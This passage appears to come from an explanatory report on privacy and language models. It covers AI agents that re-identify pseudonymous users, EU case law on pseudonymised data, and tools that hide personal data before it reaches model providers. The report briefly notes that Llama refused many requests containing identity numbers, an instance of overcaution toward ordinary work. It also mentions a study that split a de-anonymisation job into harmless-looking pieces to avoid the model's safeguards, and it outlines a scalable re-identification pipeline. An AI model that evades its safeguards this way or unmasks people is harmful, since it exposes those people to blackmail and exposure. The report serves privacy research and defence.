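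Researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so their identities could be checked. A language model summarised each user's posts into a description and removed names, account handles and personal web addresses, but left in details such as employers and interests. An agent then used the description to search the web for the person. It named the right person for 226 of the 338, or 67 per cent, and a wrong person for 25. For nearly all the others it gave no name. Each search cost between one and four dollars.

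These users had never tried to hide, and people who link to their LinkedIn page probably also write more freely about their jobs. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and expect most pseudonymous accounts to be harder to identify.

A second test comes closer to the therapy notes. Anthropic, an AI company, had published interviews in which 125 scientists talked about how they used AI, with some details blacked out to protect them. Lermen's team gave the agent 33 interviews in which the scientists described past research. It named 11 people, and the team judged nine of the names to be right, but they had no answer key and checked by hand, so the count is uncertain. An earlier study by Li had identified six scientists out of 24 by splitting the job into harmless-looking pieces to avoid triggering the model's safeguards. Lermen's team didn't need to do this. They report 50 per cent more matches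 than Li, but they also tried more interviews, and the success rates are nearly the same (27 and 25 per cent).

The team also built a process that can handle thousands of people at once without web search. Applied to Ines's note, it would work roughly like this. A model extracts the telling facts, such as a job teaching cello in a small coastal town and a divorce in May. A program converts these facts into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, does the same for every profile in a large collection of named people, and picks out the profiles whose numbers are closest. A stronger model then processes this shortlist, selects the most likely person and gives a confidence level. The attacker ignores every answer below a confidence level he chooses.

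The last two steps matter most. When the team matched Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles and allowed only one wrong name in a hundred, the full process found 45.1 per cent of the people. Without the model that reads the shortlist, it found 4.4 per cent. An older method, adapted from a well-known attack on Netflix's film ratings, found 0.1 per cent. Every account had a true match in the collection, which made the tests easier.

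The result also depended heavily on what people wrote about. When the team tried to link the same person's posts in different film discussion groups on Reddit, the share fell to 2.8 per cent at the same accuracy. Therapy notes often include details, such as an employer or a divorce, that people rarely mention when discussing films.

Models can also guess facts about a writer without identifying them. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, the comments of 520 Reddit users and had it guess details such as their location, age and income. Its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab's team that the models mostly detect what a skilled investigator would, but far more cheaply.

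### Would it have paid to identify the patients?

The convictions in the Vastaamo case allow a rough estimate of the blackmailer's earnings. If the 20 completed extortions mean that about 20 patients paid, and each paid 200 euros, he made 4,000 euros from more than 20,000 people, or about 20 cents per person. At one to four dollars a search, identifying the patients would have cost him more than he made, even if every search had succeeded. On these figures, separate storage would have made the mass blackmail unprofitable, though some people may have paid without reporting it, and searches will get cheaper.

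It would have been much weaker protection against someone who wanted to read about one particular patient. A former husband or a tabloid would readily pay four dollars, and the former husband could recognise his ex-wife without an agent.

Wrong guesses cause a different kind of harm. In the Hacker News test, the agent named the wrong person for about 7 per cent of the profiles. Lermen and colleagues argue that an attacker's rate of wrong guesses should be much the same for other people, even if he correctly identifies fewer of them. Suppose an agent works through 1,000 anonymous therapy notes and names the right patient for 50 and a wrong person for 74. Most of the names it gives would be wrong, and 74 people would be linked to somebody else's drinking or affair. An attacker who wants to avoid this can demand more confidence and accept fewer names, but a blackmailer may not bother.

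### Destroying the key

If replacing names is not enough, the therapy company can encrypt the notes themselves, using a separate key for each patient and storing the keys away from the notes. When Ines has ended her treatment and the law no longer requires the company to keep her file, it can destroy her key, a method of deletion called crypto-shredding. Every encrypted copy of her notes then becomes unreadable at once, including those on backup tapes that are hard to reach.

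Destroying the encryption key can protect even copies of the data that have already been stolen. If the company destroys the key before the thief gets it, he can't read the file unless someone breaks the cipher. The data remains at risk if a copy of the key survives in a backup.

Destroying the key doesn't protect notes that someone has already read, because that person may have kept a readable copy. The therapist's own program also decrypts notes throughout the day, and it may leave readable text in a search index, a printout or an email to another clinic. Vastaamo's database was readable when the blackmailer published it, so by October 2020 destroying a key could not have helped Auer.

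Unlike revoking a token, crypto-shredding is also final, because when the therapy company destroys Ines's key, it loses her notes too. The company therefore can't use it in an emergency for patients still in treatment unless it first decrypts their notes and re-encrypts them under new keys.

### Comments sent to a consultant under codes

Privacy law applies only to personal data, so it also matters legally whether coded text still counts as information about a person. The EU's highest court ruled on this question in September 2025, in a case about comments from bank shareholders.

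Banco Popular Español failed in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the former shareholders and creditors, and it asked them for comments. It replaced their names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to them, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. It then passed comments to Deloitte, a consulting firm. A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data* reports that the SRB had not told people that Deloitte would receive them.

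Several of them complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, which decided that the SRB should have told them. The SRB challenged the decision in court, arguing that the comments were not personal data in Deloitte's hands because Deloitte could not tell who had written them. In 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the regulator's decision, partly because the regulator had not considered the question from Deloitte's position. The higher court, the Court of Justice, set that judgment aside (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P*, 2025).

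The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions (Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025)). The regulator did not have to analyse each comment's content, purpose and effect to establish this. The same reasoning seems right for therapy notes, because what Ines thinks of her divorce is about her even when a code replaces her name.

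Information is personal data only if the person it relates to is also identifiable, and the parties disagreed about who must be able to identify them. The regulator argued that coded data should count as personal for everyone as long as anyone held the key, but the Court rejected this. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that the answer depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The same file can therefore be personal data for the SRB, which has the key, but not for Deloitte, if Deloitte has no realistic way to identify the people who wrote the comments.

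The SRB still lost. An organisation that collects people's data must tell them at that moment who will receive it, and the SRB knew who the commenters were when it collected their comments. Clifford Chance summarises the rule as a test from the viewpoint of the controller, the organisation that decides how and why to use the data, at the time of collection. Whether Deloitte could later find out who the commenters were did not affect this duty. This makes sense, because someone who objects to Deloitte receiving her comment needs to know about it before she writes.

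The judgment interpreted a law that binds only EU institutions. But Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* points out that this law and the GDPR define personal data and pseudonymisation in identical words. The reasoning therefore also applies to private companies, including those that send coded text to an outside language model.

### A legal test that depends on the price of a search

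The GDPR's preamble lists cost, time and available technology among the factors that decide whether someone can reasonably identify a person. When identification took an investigator several hours, a consultant who received thousands of coded comments could plausibly say that he had no reasonable means of finding out who wrote them. At a few dollars per person, that claim is harder to maintain for comments that mention a job or a town. A file's legal status can therefore change even if its contents don't, and someone who received data that wasn't personal in 2020 may hold personal data today without knowing it.

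The courts have not settled this. A recipient whose contract forbids it to look for the authors could reply that a search is not a reasonable means, and a legal or contractual ban carries some weight. It carries less after a theft, because the thief never signed the contract.

EU guidance was stricter before the judgment. In January 2025 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation for public comment. Under the draft, coded data remained personal data even when someone else held the key. That is hard to reconcile with the Court's decision eight months later, and the board began revising the text.

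In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of its "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. Under the new definition, information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. The Commission said this would codify the Court's case law. In February 2026 the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor jointly urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, which they said goes well beyond the case law and narrows people's protection.

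They have a point about one sentence of the proposal, which says that data would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the people in it. The Court had reasoned that when an organisation passes data to someone who can identify those people, the data may count as personal for the sender too. Suppose a consultant who can't identify P5083 sells the notes to a company that can. The proposed wording might let the consultant treat the sale as outside privacy law, and Ines could then complain only about the buyer.

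When the two regulators gave their opinion, the European Parliament and the member states had not yet agreed on a text, and the board had not issued its final guidelines.

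## Documents sent to an outside language model with personal data replaced

The Single Resolution Board coded shareholders' comments once, before passing them to a consultant. A lawyer or doctor who uses an outside language model may need to do the same with several documents a day, and wants the real names back in the model's answers. Software on the user's own computer can replace personal data with surrogates before a document leaves and restore the data when the answer arrives.

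The sender has to replace personal data before sending a document because they can do little to protect it afterwards. Jathanna (2026) points out in *SurrogateShield* that users can't check what a provider does with their text, and that a breach, subpoena or policy change can expose anything on its servers.

### One letter, out and back

Suppose Ines Marlow writes to a housing charity: "Dear Mr Teague, I rent 14 Quay Street, Harrow Bay, from my aunt, Ruth Marlow. The boiler broke in May and she won't repair it. My National Insurance number is QQ 12 34 56 C. Yours, Ines Marlow." Mr Teague wants a language model to draft a letter to the aunt. The round trip runs as follows:

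1. **Detect.** A program on his computer searches the letter for personal data and marks the three names, the address and the number.
2. **Replace.** The program puts a numbered label in place of each one and records the pairs in a table. The letter now reads: "Dear [PERSON_1], I rent [ADDRESS_1] from my aunt, [PERSON_2]. The boiler broke in May and she won't repair it. My National Insurance number is [NI_1]. Yours, [PERSON_3]."
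3. **Send.** The provider gets this version along with Mr Teague's instructions. The table stays on his computer.
4. **Receive.** The model's draft begins: "Dear [PERSON_2], I am writing on behalf of [PERSON_3], who rents [ADDRESS_1] from you."
5. **Restore.** The program looks up each label, and Mr Teague sees a letter to Ruth Marlow about Ines Marlow and 14 Quay Street.

If he then asks for a politer version, his software sends the whole conversation again. A tool that replaces names only in the newest message would send the earlier messages with the real names. Jathanna's program avoids this by keeping two copies of the conversation, one with real values to show on the screen and one with surrogates to send to the provider.

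The provider still learns that somebody's aunt won't repair a boiler. As with the therapy notes, such details can sometimes identify a person even when the name has been replaced.

### What can go wrong on the way

The detector may miss a value. If it misses the signature, the provider receives the name Ines Marlow. Mr Teague probably won't notice, because the restored draft looks the same either way.

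The model may also change a label or make one up. It might write [TENANT_3] for [PERSON_3], or refer to a letting agency as [ORG_1] although the letter mentions no agency. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes a program that restores a label only if it matches an entry in the table and passes further checks, and leaves anything else as it is. Mr Teague then has to fill in any remaining label himself, but the brackets make it hard to overlook.

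Finally, the program may restore the wrong value. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, reports that an early version of his tool gave people with the same surname the same label, so a landlord and a tenant became one party. In Mr Teague's case, the restored letter might ask Ines to repair her own boiler. Beskorovainyi considers this worse than a leak because users are unlikely to notice it. That seems too strong, since users don't notice leaks either, and someone who reads the letter before posting it can correct a wrong name.

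### A test on 2,000 documents

Beskorovainyi tested five existing open tools and a simple set of pattern rules on Russian and British documents. He set four thresholds before running them. A tool should find at least 99 per cent of structured identifiers, such as passport, health-service and bank card numbers, and at least 95 per cent of names, addresses and organisations. It should leave a value visible in at most 2 per cent of documents and correctly restore at least 99 per cent of the labels in a model's answers. A tool passed only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval met the threshold.

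He gave a tool no credit for results on a dataset that the tool's own developers had released. The rule mattered for GLiNER Guard, which found 87.1 per cent of the identifiers in its developers' Russian dataset but only 70.8 per cent in another.

No existing tool met all the thresholds on public datasets, but the best came fairly close. The Russian tool pii-guard left a value visible in 0.7 per cent of texts, and GLiNER Guard left one visible in 4.0 per cent of British texts. Most of these texts were much shorter than a contract or a medical report, so Beskorovainyi wrote a program that generates whole documents, including contracts, certificates, business letters, personnel papers and hospital discharge summaries. It adds typing errors and irregular spacing to about 40 per cent of them, and writes some numbers in words, with dots or with a wrong digit.

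His final test used 1,000 new documents in each language. The table gives the share of these documents in which a tool left at least one whole value visible.

| Tool | Russian documents | British documents |
|---|---|---|
| pii-guard | 60.8% | Russian only |
| GLiNER Guard Omni | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| Presidio | 87.1% | 61.1% |
| OpenAI privacy-filter | 97.0% | 81.1% |
| Prompt Anonymizer | English only | 100% |
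| Pattern rules alone | 100% | 100% |
| pii-roundtrip, Beskorovainyi's own engine | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Some of these figures make the existing tools look worse than they are. Pii-guard has no category for organisations, and its rate falls to 31.5 per cent when they are excluded. With the same exclusion, OpenAI's tool leaks in 33.0 per cent of British documents, fewer than GLiNER Guard. The added errors also raise the rates considerably. In documents without them, pii-guard left a value visible in 41.2 per cent and GLiNER Guard in 38.3 per cent.

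The table uses a lenient test for addresses, counting one as visible only if all of it remains. A document therefore passes if a tool hides the postcode but leaves the street and town. When Beskorovainyi counted a document as a failure if any part of a value was visible, the existing tools failed on 83.5 to 100 per cent of documents. His engine failed on 0.8 per cent of Russian documents and 0.2 per cent of English ones.

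### Why 99 per cent is not enough for a long document

A British document in this test held about 26 values on average. Suppose a tool finds 99 per cent of all values and its misses are independent of each other. The chance that it finds all 26 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 26 times, or 0.77, so it leaks something in 23 per cent of documents. The same calculation gives the following leak rates for other lengths:

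| Share of values found | 1 value | 10 values | 26 values | 100 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 74% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 23% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 2.6% | 10% |

A tool could therefore pass Beskorovainyi's 99 per cent threshold for identifiers and still fail badly on his 2 per cent threshold for documents. To keep leaks to 2 per cent of documents with 26 values each, it can miss no more than about one value in 1,300.

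GLiNER Guard's results fit this arithmetic well. The British documents contained about 12.6 identifiers each, of which it found 95.4 per cent, and about 13.2 names, addresses and organisations, of which it found 88.9 per cent. Multiplying the chances together predicts that 88 per cent of documents would have at least one value not fully hidden. The actual figure was 83.5 per cent, probably a little lower because misses cluster in the documents with typing errors, which leaves more of the others with no misses.

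If 2 per cent of documents leak a value, somebody who sends one document every working day for a month has about a one in three chance of exposing at least one value.

### How far to trust the engine's result

The new engine adds rules to two existing detection models, GLiNER Guard for both languages and pii-guard for Russian only. Once it finds a name, it hides every mention in the document, including Russian forms with different endings and mentions in capitalized headings. This prevents a common error, in which GLiNER Guard sometimes hid a full name in the text but left it in the signature. Other rules test the check digits of numbers and hide each address in full.

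These are sensible measures, but Beskorovainyi built the engine and also designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. All the data is synthetic, and he developed the engine on documents from the same generator that produced the final test. He used six earlier sets to find errors and then changed the engine.

Beskorovainyi published the last set of documents, the code and the rules for judging the results before he ran anything on those documents, and promised to report the outcome whatever it was. This rules out tuning the engine to those particular documents, but the engine could still be fitted to patterns in the generator's output, such as where it puts an address or how it garbles a number. The engine found all 12,636 British identifiers, but its check-digit rules share code with the generator, and Beskorovainyi calls that result close to circular.

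The engine's advantage was smaller on Nemotron-PII, a synthetic dataset from the chip company Nvidia. The engine left a value visible in 0.9 per cent of texts, against 4.0 per cent for GLiNER Guard. That is a fourfold improvement, compared with an almost three-hundredfold one on Beskorovainyi's own documents. This test still favours the engine somewhat, because Beskorovainyi had inserted most of the identifiers with his own generator. Of the 553 identifiers that came with the dataset, the engine found 552 and GLiNER Guard found 548.

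### What came back from the models

To test restoration, Beskorovainyi had two open models, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 12 billion, write a summary of each document and a reply to it. Each model produced 380 answers per language. Across the 760 English answers, only one label failed. Gemma altered 63 labels and Qwen two, but the engine recognised them all. An earlier version had failed when a model dropped a label's opening or closing bracket.

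A program that requires the exact format fails to restore far more labels. Pii-guard uses longer labels that look like web code. In one answer, Gemma left out the closing slash in 29 of them, and pii-guard restored none of the 29. A program with looser matching restored them all. No program can restore labels that are missing altogether. When Beskorovainyi used the instructions that come with pii-guard, Qwen described the people in words or left them out in 25 of 40 answers.

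Restoring Russian names is harder because their endings change with their role in the sentence, so the program has to produce the form that fits instead of pasting back the stored name. The engine borrowed this step from pii-guard, which often produced a wrong form, such as the plural "Kharitony" for a man called Kharitonov. With the worse of the two models, only 94.6 per cent of name labels came back correctly, below the 99 per cent threshold. About a quarter of the Russian answers contained at least one wrong name.

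Beskorovainyi had missed this in earlier rounds because his scoring program accepted the plural as a form of the surname. Under the old scoring, Russian restoration would have looked at least 99.8 per cent correct.

The scoring checks that a value appears somewhere in the restored answer, but not that it appears in the right place, so a letter that swapped the names of Ines Marlow and her aunt would pass. The restoration rate also doesn't count labels that the model invented. Qwen invented 106 and Gemma none. In the saved examples, the typical case was [ORG_2] in a reply to a certificate that named only one organisation.

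### Invented people in place of labels

A label makes it obvious that something is missing. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a program that instead replaces each real value with an invented one of the same kind, so the text it sends looks ordinary.

For phone, card and Social Security numbers, the program encrypts the digits with FF1, the format-preserving method that NIST still recommends, and puts the spaces and hyphens back. The phone number 079 229 1265 becomes 826 334 6183, and the program can recover the original with the key alone. Most encrypted card numbers fail the check-digit test, so a model asked to validate a card would usually give the wrong answer.

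Encrypting the letters of a name would produce gibberish, so the program picks another name from a list:

1. It puts the name in a standard form, so that "Marie Curie" and "MARIE CURIE" count as the same person.
2. It combines the name with a secret key in a keyed hash, which gives a number.
3. It uses the number as a position in a list of names of the same kind. Here that leads to "Ágnes Orosz".
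4. If another person in the conversation already has that name, it tries the next candidate.
5. It records the pair in a vault on the user's device, because it can't run the hash backwards.

The program derives new keys for every session. In the next conversation, Marie Curie becomes "Lucie Musil", so the provider can't use the surrogates to link the two conversations. Within a session, the surrogates reveal some things by design, such as the apparent gender of a name, the number of words in it and whether the same person appears twice. Elmahallawy and colleagues prove that they reveal nothing else about a replaced value if the cryptography is secure and the program encrypts each date separately.

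Their main results come from 10,000 short texts that a program had generated from templates:

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection recall | Known personal values that the detector marks at least in part | 97.9% |
| Protection | Items the detector marked that the program then changes | 95.2% |
| Exact round trip | Changed items that the program can turn back into exactly the original | 99.9% |

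Nearly all of the shortfall in protection comes from vague expressions such as "next week", which the detector marks as dates but which contain no digits to change. Most of these are harmless. The 99.9 per cent figure measures how well the program reverses its own replacements, without a model's answer in between.

Elmahallawy and colleagues tested three small models from 2024 (Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3.5-mini) and measured how many surrogates the models repeated separately from how many the program restored. The models repeated 42, 49 and 80 per cent of the surrogates, and the program correctly restored every one they repeated. The omissions do not necessarily indicate a failure, since an answer often has no reason to mention a phone number. In a similar test, 38.4 per cent of the real values appeared in Llama's answers when it saw them directly, compared with 38.2 per cent when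 they were replaced with surrogates and then restored.

In 664 requests that people had sent to a chatbot, 27 per cent of personal values reached the provider unchanged, and about one request in three leaked something. In 1,000 of the template texts, only 2.9 per cent of personal values got through. Real people mention personal matters in ways that templates don't cover, so any synthetic test, including Beskorovainyi's, may understate how much leaks in real use.

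Replacing labels with invented names made no difference to these leaks. Rescriber, a tool that uses labels such as [NAME1], leaked the same 27 per cent with the same detector. Tools that rewrite the whole request leak less but discard much of it. SEAL, a small local model that does this, let through 0.2 per cent of the values but kept only 13 per cent of the words. When a user asked which master's programmes to combine for a career at Boeing, SEAL turned this into a vague question about options at different organisations.

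### Labels or lifelike names

Neither labels nor invented values are clearly more likely to reappear in a model's output. Llama repeated 48 per cent of Rescriber's labels and 42 per cent of the invented values. Gemma repeated more of the invented values (49 per cent) than the labels (43 per cent), as did Phi (80 and 69 per cent). These models are small, and the larger models in Beskorovainyi's study seldom damaged the labels they used.

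Invented values can also trigger refusals, because a text full of identity numbers looks like a request to process somebody's private data. In a test of 40 requests, Llama refused 22 when they contained invented values and 19 when they contained the real ones. When Elmahallawy and colleagues told it that the values were synthetic and to repeat them exactly, it refused 16 and repeated 52 of the 137 surrogates, up from 31.

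The two kinds of replacement mislead a model in different ways, and a label does so by removing facts. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) describe a question about solar eclipses in which their software had replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location labels. The model then chose the wrong answer. Another question asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science. When a label replaced "Europe", the model answered with a tag of its own that meant only "country name". Telling the model that the text was anonymised didn't help.

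Numbering the labels helps. On a set of reasoning puzzles with several characters, GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 with numbered labels, 0.58 when each label gave only a category and 0.52 when all the replacements were identical. Without numbers, the model can't tell characters apart, such as an aunt and a niece. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and newer models may do better with all three formats.

An invented value adds false facts. In one example in *Veil-Then-Reveal*, the program changed the name in a reminder from Richmond Bowie Deckow to Samantha Leonard before sending it to the model. The model wrote that it would contact "her", and the pronoun stayed after the program restored the name. Marie and Pierre Curie become Ágnes Orosz and Carlo Krogh, and without the shared surname a model would no longer guess that they are related.

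More realistic substitutes can be more misleading. In the question about master's programmes, Veil-Then-Reveal replaced Boeing with Lopez-Melton, a made-up company that the model could know nothing about. A tool called Hide and Seek replaced it with SpaceX, and the model gave advice on becoming a technical leader at SpaceX. If the tool had then put Boeing back, the user could have received advice meant for SpaceX as if it were about Boeing, but the tool's restoring model instead returned a single sentence in Chinese.

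Jathanna favours realistic surrogates. In tests of Jathanna's own system, they scored 94.85 per cent on BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in wording and meaning, while plain category labels scored 81.59 per cent. This is only weak evidence that realistic surrogates produce better answers, because "My name is Ashley Wise" is closer to an ordinary sentence than "My name is [PERSON]".

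Invented names can also be left behind in the final text. If the model shortens "Samantha Leonard" to "Ms Leonard", a program that looks for the exact name won't put the real one back. Mr Teague's letter to the aunt would then mention a stranger in a sentence that otherwise looks normal, whereas a leftover [PERSON_3] would be much easier to spot.

### Hiding a missed name among false ones

Invented names hide a real name that detection missed better than bracketed labels do. If the name Marlow is left in a letter full of bracketed labels, any reader knows it is real, whereas among invented names it could be one more invention. Hospitals use this effect, known as "hiding in plain sight", when they prepare patient notes for researchers. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes it as a safeguard for names that the hospital's detection software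 misses.

Replacing personal data seems to work well against human readers. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* puts the recall of the best detectors at 97 to 99 per cent, and cites two studies in which even clinicians reading altered versions of their own notes found it nearly impossible to pick out the real names.

The round trip loses part of this protection. Suppose the program changes Ines Marlow to Clara Webb throughout a long file but misses one "Ms Marlow". A reader who sees the same tenant called both Webb and Marlow can guess which name is real. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* warns that consistent replacement exposes missed names in this way, and that drawing a new random name for each mention hides them. Researchers who study patient notes can sometimes accept random names, but Mr Teague needs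 consistent ones because the model would otherwise treat one tenant's complaints about the boiler as coming from several tenants.

The method also offers little protection against someone who already knows whom to look for. A person who searches the provider's logs for "Ines Marlow" will find her even if the names around hers are false.

Jathanna asked a Claude model to recover the original values from 100 altered requests. It recovered 1.53 per cent of the values from texts with labels and none from texts with invented values. The difference is small, but it makes sense because a label shows an attacker where to guess.

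Numbered labels seem the better choice for Mr Teague, who reads every draft before he posts it. Invented names suit a user who worries more about personal data the detector misses than about an occasional wrong pronoun.

### After the session ends

Suppose the provider's logs leak a year later. If Mr Teague's program deleted its table when the conversation ended, nobody, including Mr Teague, can look up who [PERSON_3] was. He doesn't have to void the label or issue a new one, because no shop, bank or government office ever accepted it. Revocation here means deleting the table, which he can do on his own before anyone knows of a leak.

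A program that computes surrogates from keys must destroy the keys as well as the vault, so Veil-Then-Reveal discards both when the session ends.

After that, Mr Teague can't reopen the old conversation and restore the personal data in its answers. If he wants to return to the case next week, his program has to keep the mapping and protect it like any other vault. Beskorovainyi's engine can encrypt the mapping and store it on the user's computer.

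Destroying the mapping doesn't protect the values that detection missed, because they are in the log as plain text. A bank can replace a missed card number, but if the program missed Ines's name, the log shows that she is in dispute with her aunt. Mr Teague won't know which values the program missed, since it would have replaced any it recognised. If he kept an exact copy of each text he sent, he could run a better detector over the copies after a leak and ask for new numbers where an issuer can supply them.

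## Coding agents that see handles in place of paths, addresses and keys

Mr Teague could read Ines Marlow's letter before he sent it to a language model, but a programmer who uses a coding agent can rarely check the text first, because the agent collects most of it itself. Its tools read files, run commands and install software on the programmer's computer. Their output joins the transcript, which the model rereads at every step. If the first command of a 50-step task prints a password, the provider receives that password 49 times.

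*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case from an audit of agent session logs. An agent ran `ps`, which lists the programs running on a computer and the commands that started them. The output included an API key, a kind of password that one program uses to identify itself to another. Nobody had typed the key into the conversation. Many scanners would have missed it because they look for a line such as "api_key=" followed by the key, and this key was a fallback value in the middle of a longer expression.

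Kenney, Ahmadi and Lusson (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, warn that a key in the transcript can end up in generated code, error messages, logs and memory. Many agents also use a router, a service that forwards requests to several providers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that every tool input and output is readable text inside the router.

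### From a confidential path to a command

SlotGuard, which Xia and Park built at the University of Illinois, rewrites the transcript on the programmer's computer before each step. It substitutes labels for file paths, email addresses and computer names, which reveal something about a person or company, and invented keys for API keys and passwords, which give access.

Suppose Alice, who works at a company called Acme, asks her agent how many pages each document in the legal folder has. One of them is a plan to dismiss an employee. Its path, which Xia and Park use as their example, is /Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf. The agent's work would go roughly as follows:

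1. **Detect.** The agent lists the folder. SlotGuard's rules recognise /Users/alice/acme as Alice's workspace. No simple rule can tell that "layoff_bob" is sensitive, so an optional small language model on her computer reads the text and proposes further values to hide. SlotGuard accepts a proposal only if those exact characters occur in the text and the type of value is one it may replace.
2. **Replace.** The path becomes [REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf. ("Repo" is short for repository, a project's collection of files.)
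3. **Record.** SlotGuard stores both pairs in a table for this session. If the same path turns up 20 steps later, it gets the same labels.
4. **Request.** The provider's model sees a PDF in a legal folder and asks for a page-counting program to run on it.
5. **Check.** SlotGuard confirms that each label is in the table, that it has the right type and that the finished path stays within the permitted folder. It rejects labels that the model has made up, paths that climb out of the folder, and characters that would start a second command.
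6. **Restore.** The page counter opens the real file. Its answer, "12 pages", passes through the detector on its way back to the transcript.

The provider learns that somebody has a sensitive PDF in a legal folder, but not that Acme is dismissing Bob. If Alice had asked for a summary instead, the agent would have had to send the text of the plan. Hiding Bob's name in the path would then achieve little unless the detector also found it in the document.

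The label keeps the folder and the file type because the model uses them to choose its next command. If SlotGuard had replaced the whole path with the word PATH, the model would have had no basis for choosing between a PDF reader and a spreadsheet program.

A label is a poor substitute for an API key. The model may treat the key as missing and request one, or the command containing the label may be invalid. SlotGuard therefore replaces the key with random characters in the same format, which can include the real key's length and opening letters. When a tool needs the real key, SlotGuard inserts it into the program or request and keeps it out of the transcript.

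Invented keys cause a problem when the agent writes a configuration file. If the runtime puts the real key in the file, Alice may later publish it with the rest of her code, but if it leaves the invented key there, her program can't log in.

### What the agents could still do

Xia and Park gave four models 200 small tasks in simulated software projects and compared SlotGuard with two simpler methods. One, generic redaction, permanently replaced sensitive values with labels. The other, modelled on an open tool called VibeGuard, used typed placeholders, each made of a category and a string of characters, which the software could turn back into the original values. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded.

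| What the model saw | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real values | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| SlotGuard's labels and invented keys | 100% | 98% | 93.5% | 89.5% |
| Typed placeholders | 21.5% | 20.5% | 31.5% | 38.5% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With generic redaction, all four models completed the same number of tasks, five out of 200, which suggests that the rest were impossible without a usable path or key. Typed placeholders are a fairer comparison because the software could turn them back into the real values. They identified a value as a path but hid its folder and file type, and success fell to between a fifth and two fifths. SlotGuard's advantage seems to come mostly from keeping the shape of the path, although DeepSeek still failed 21 tasks with SlotGuard that it had completed with real values.

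A smaller experiment tested the parts of SlotGuard separately. A model with 1.5 billion parameters completed all 12 tasks with real values and ten with SlotGuard. It completed six when SlotGuard used no invented keys, and also six when SlotGuard hid the ends of paths. It completed eight with typed placeholders, the method SlotGuard was meant to improve on, so both partial versions apparently did worse than that method. With only 12 tasks, a difference of two could easily be chance.

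Xia and Park wrote these tasks themselves. For a second test, they took 40 file locations from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, and placed each in four random folders, making 160 items. The models chose the right file in 90 to 95 per cent of cases with real paths, 87.5 to 95 per cent with SlotGuard and 26.9 to 36.9 per cent with typed placeholders. The second test is somewhat better evidence because other people wrote the original tasks. But its 160 items are variations on 40, and the models only had to pick a file, not finish the job.

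### What the provider could still read

In 30 simulated sessions with 9,229 paths, SlotGuard removed every character that Xia and Park had marked as sensitive. They also planted 852 keys and passwords in 200 sessions. Replacing these with typed placeholders left 23.5 per cent recoverable, and so did replacing them with invented keys alone. The leaks came from 200 keys that appeared in pieces. No single piece matched a rule, but a reader could put the pieces back together. The full version of SlotGuard, which records where fragments and altered forms of each value occur and links them, leaked none.

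The same team designed the planted keys and the linking method, so the result shows that SlotGuard handles the patterns its designers expected. Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard doesn't recognize paraphrases. If an agent's notes referred to "the file about the man in accounts who is leaving", it wouldn't connect that phrase with layoff_bob.pdf.

Detection is weakest for names that are sensitive only because of their meaning. On 30 test filenames, the rules alone found 40 per cent of the sensitive ones. With the small local model, SlotGuard found them all, though the reported scores imply that about one in six of the names it flagged was harmless. The model takes about three quarters of a second, compared with 14 millionths of a second for the rules. If a user switches the model off for speed, a name such as layoff_bob.pdf will probably reach the provider.

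SlotGuard failed on one of 24 awkward inputs, the path /root/.ssh/id_rsa. An administrator's private login key is often stored there, so an attacker would look there early.

Xia and Park did not test whether a determined reader could work out hidden values from the surrounding text. Ma, Wu and Yan (2026) ran such a test in *BodhiPromptShield*, an unreviewed preprint, using 466 simulated cases in which an agent handles private information. In a statement about each case, they blanked out one sensitive value, such as a name or an amount, and gave an attacking model four candidates for it. When their best detector had removed the value from the transcript, the model still chose correctly 64 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. This overstates the danger, because a real attacker seldom has a short list that includes the answer, but it suggests that the provider could learn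 a good deal from the unaltered parts of a transcript.

### Data that passes from one tool to another

In November 2025, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposed a way to move personal data between tools without showing it to the model. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Usually the model reads the result of one tool and copies it into its request to the next, so a customer's phone number passes through the model even if the task is only to copy it. Under the proposal, the model would instead write a short program to do the copying.

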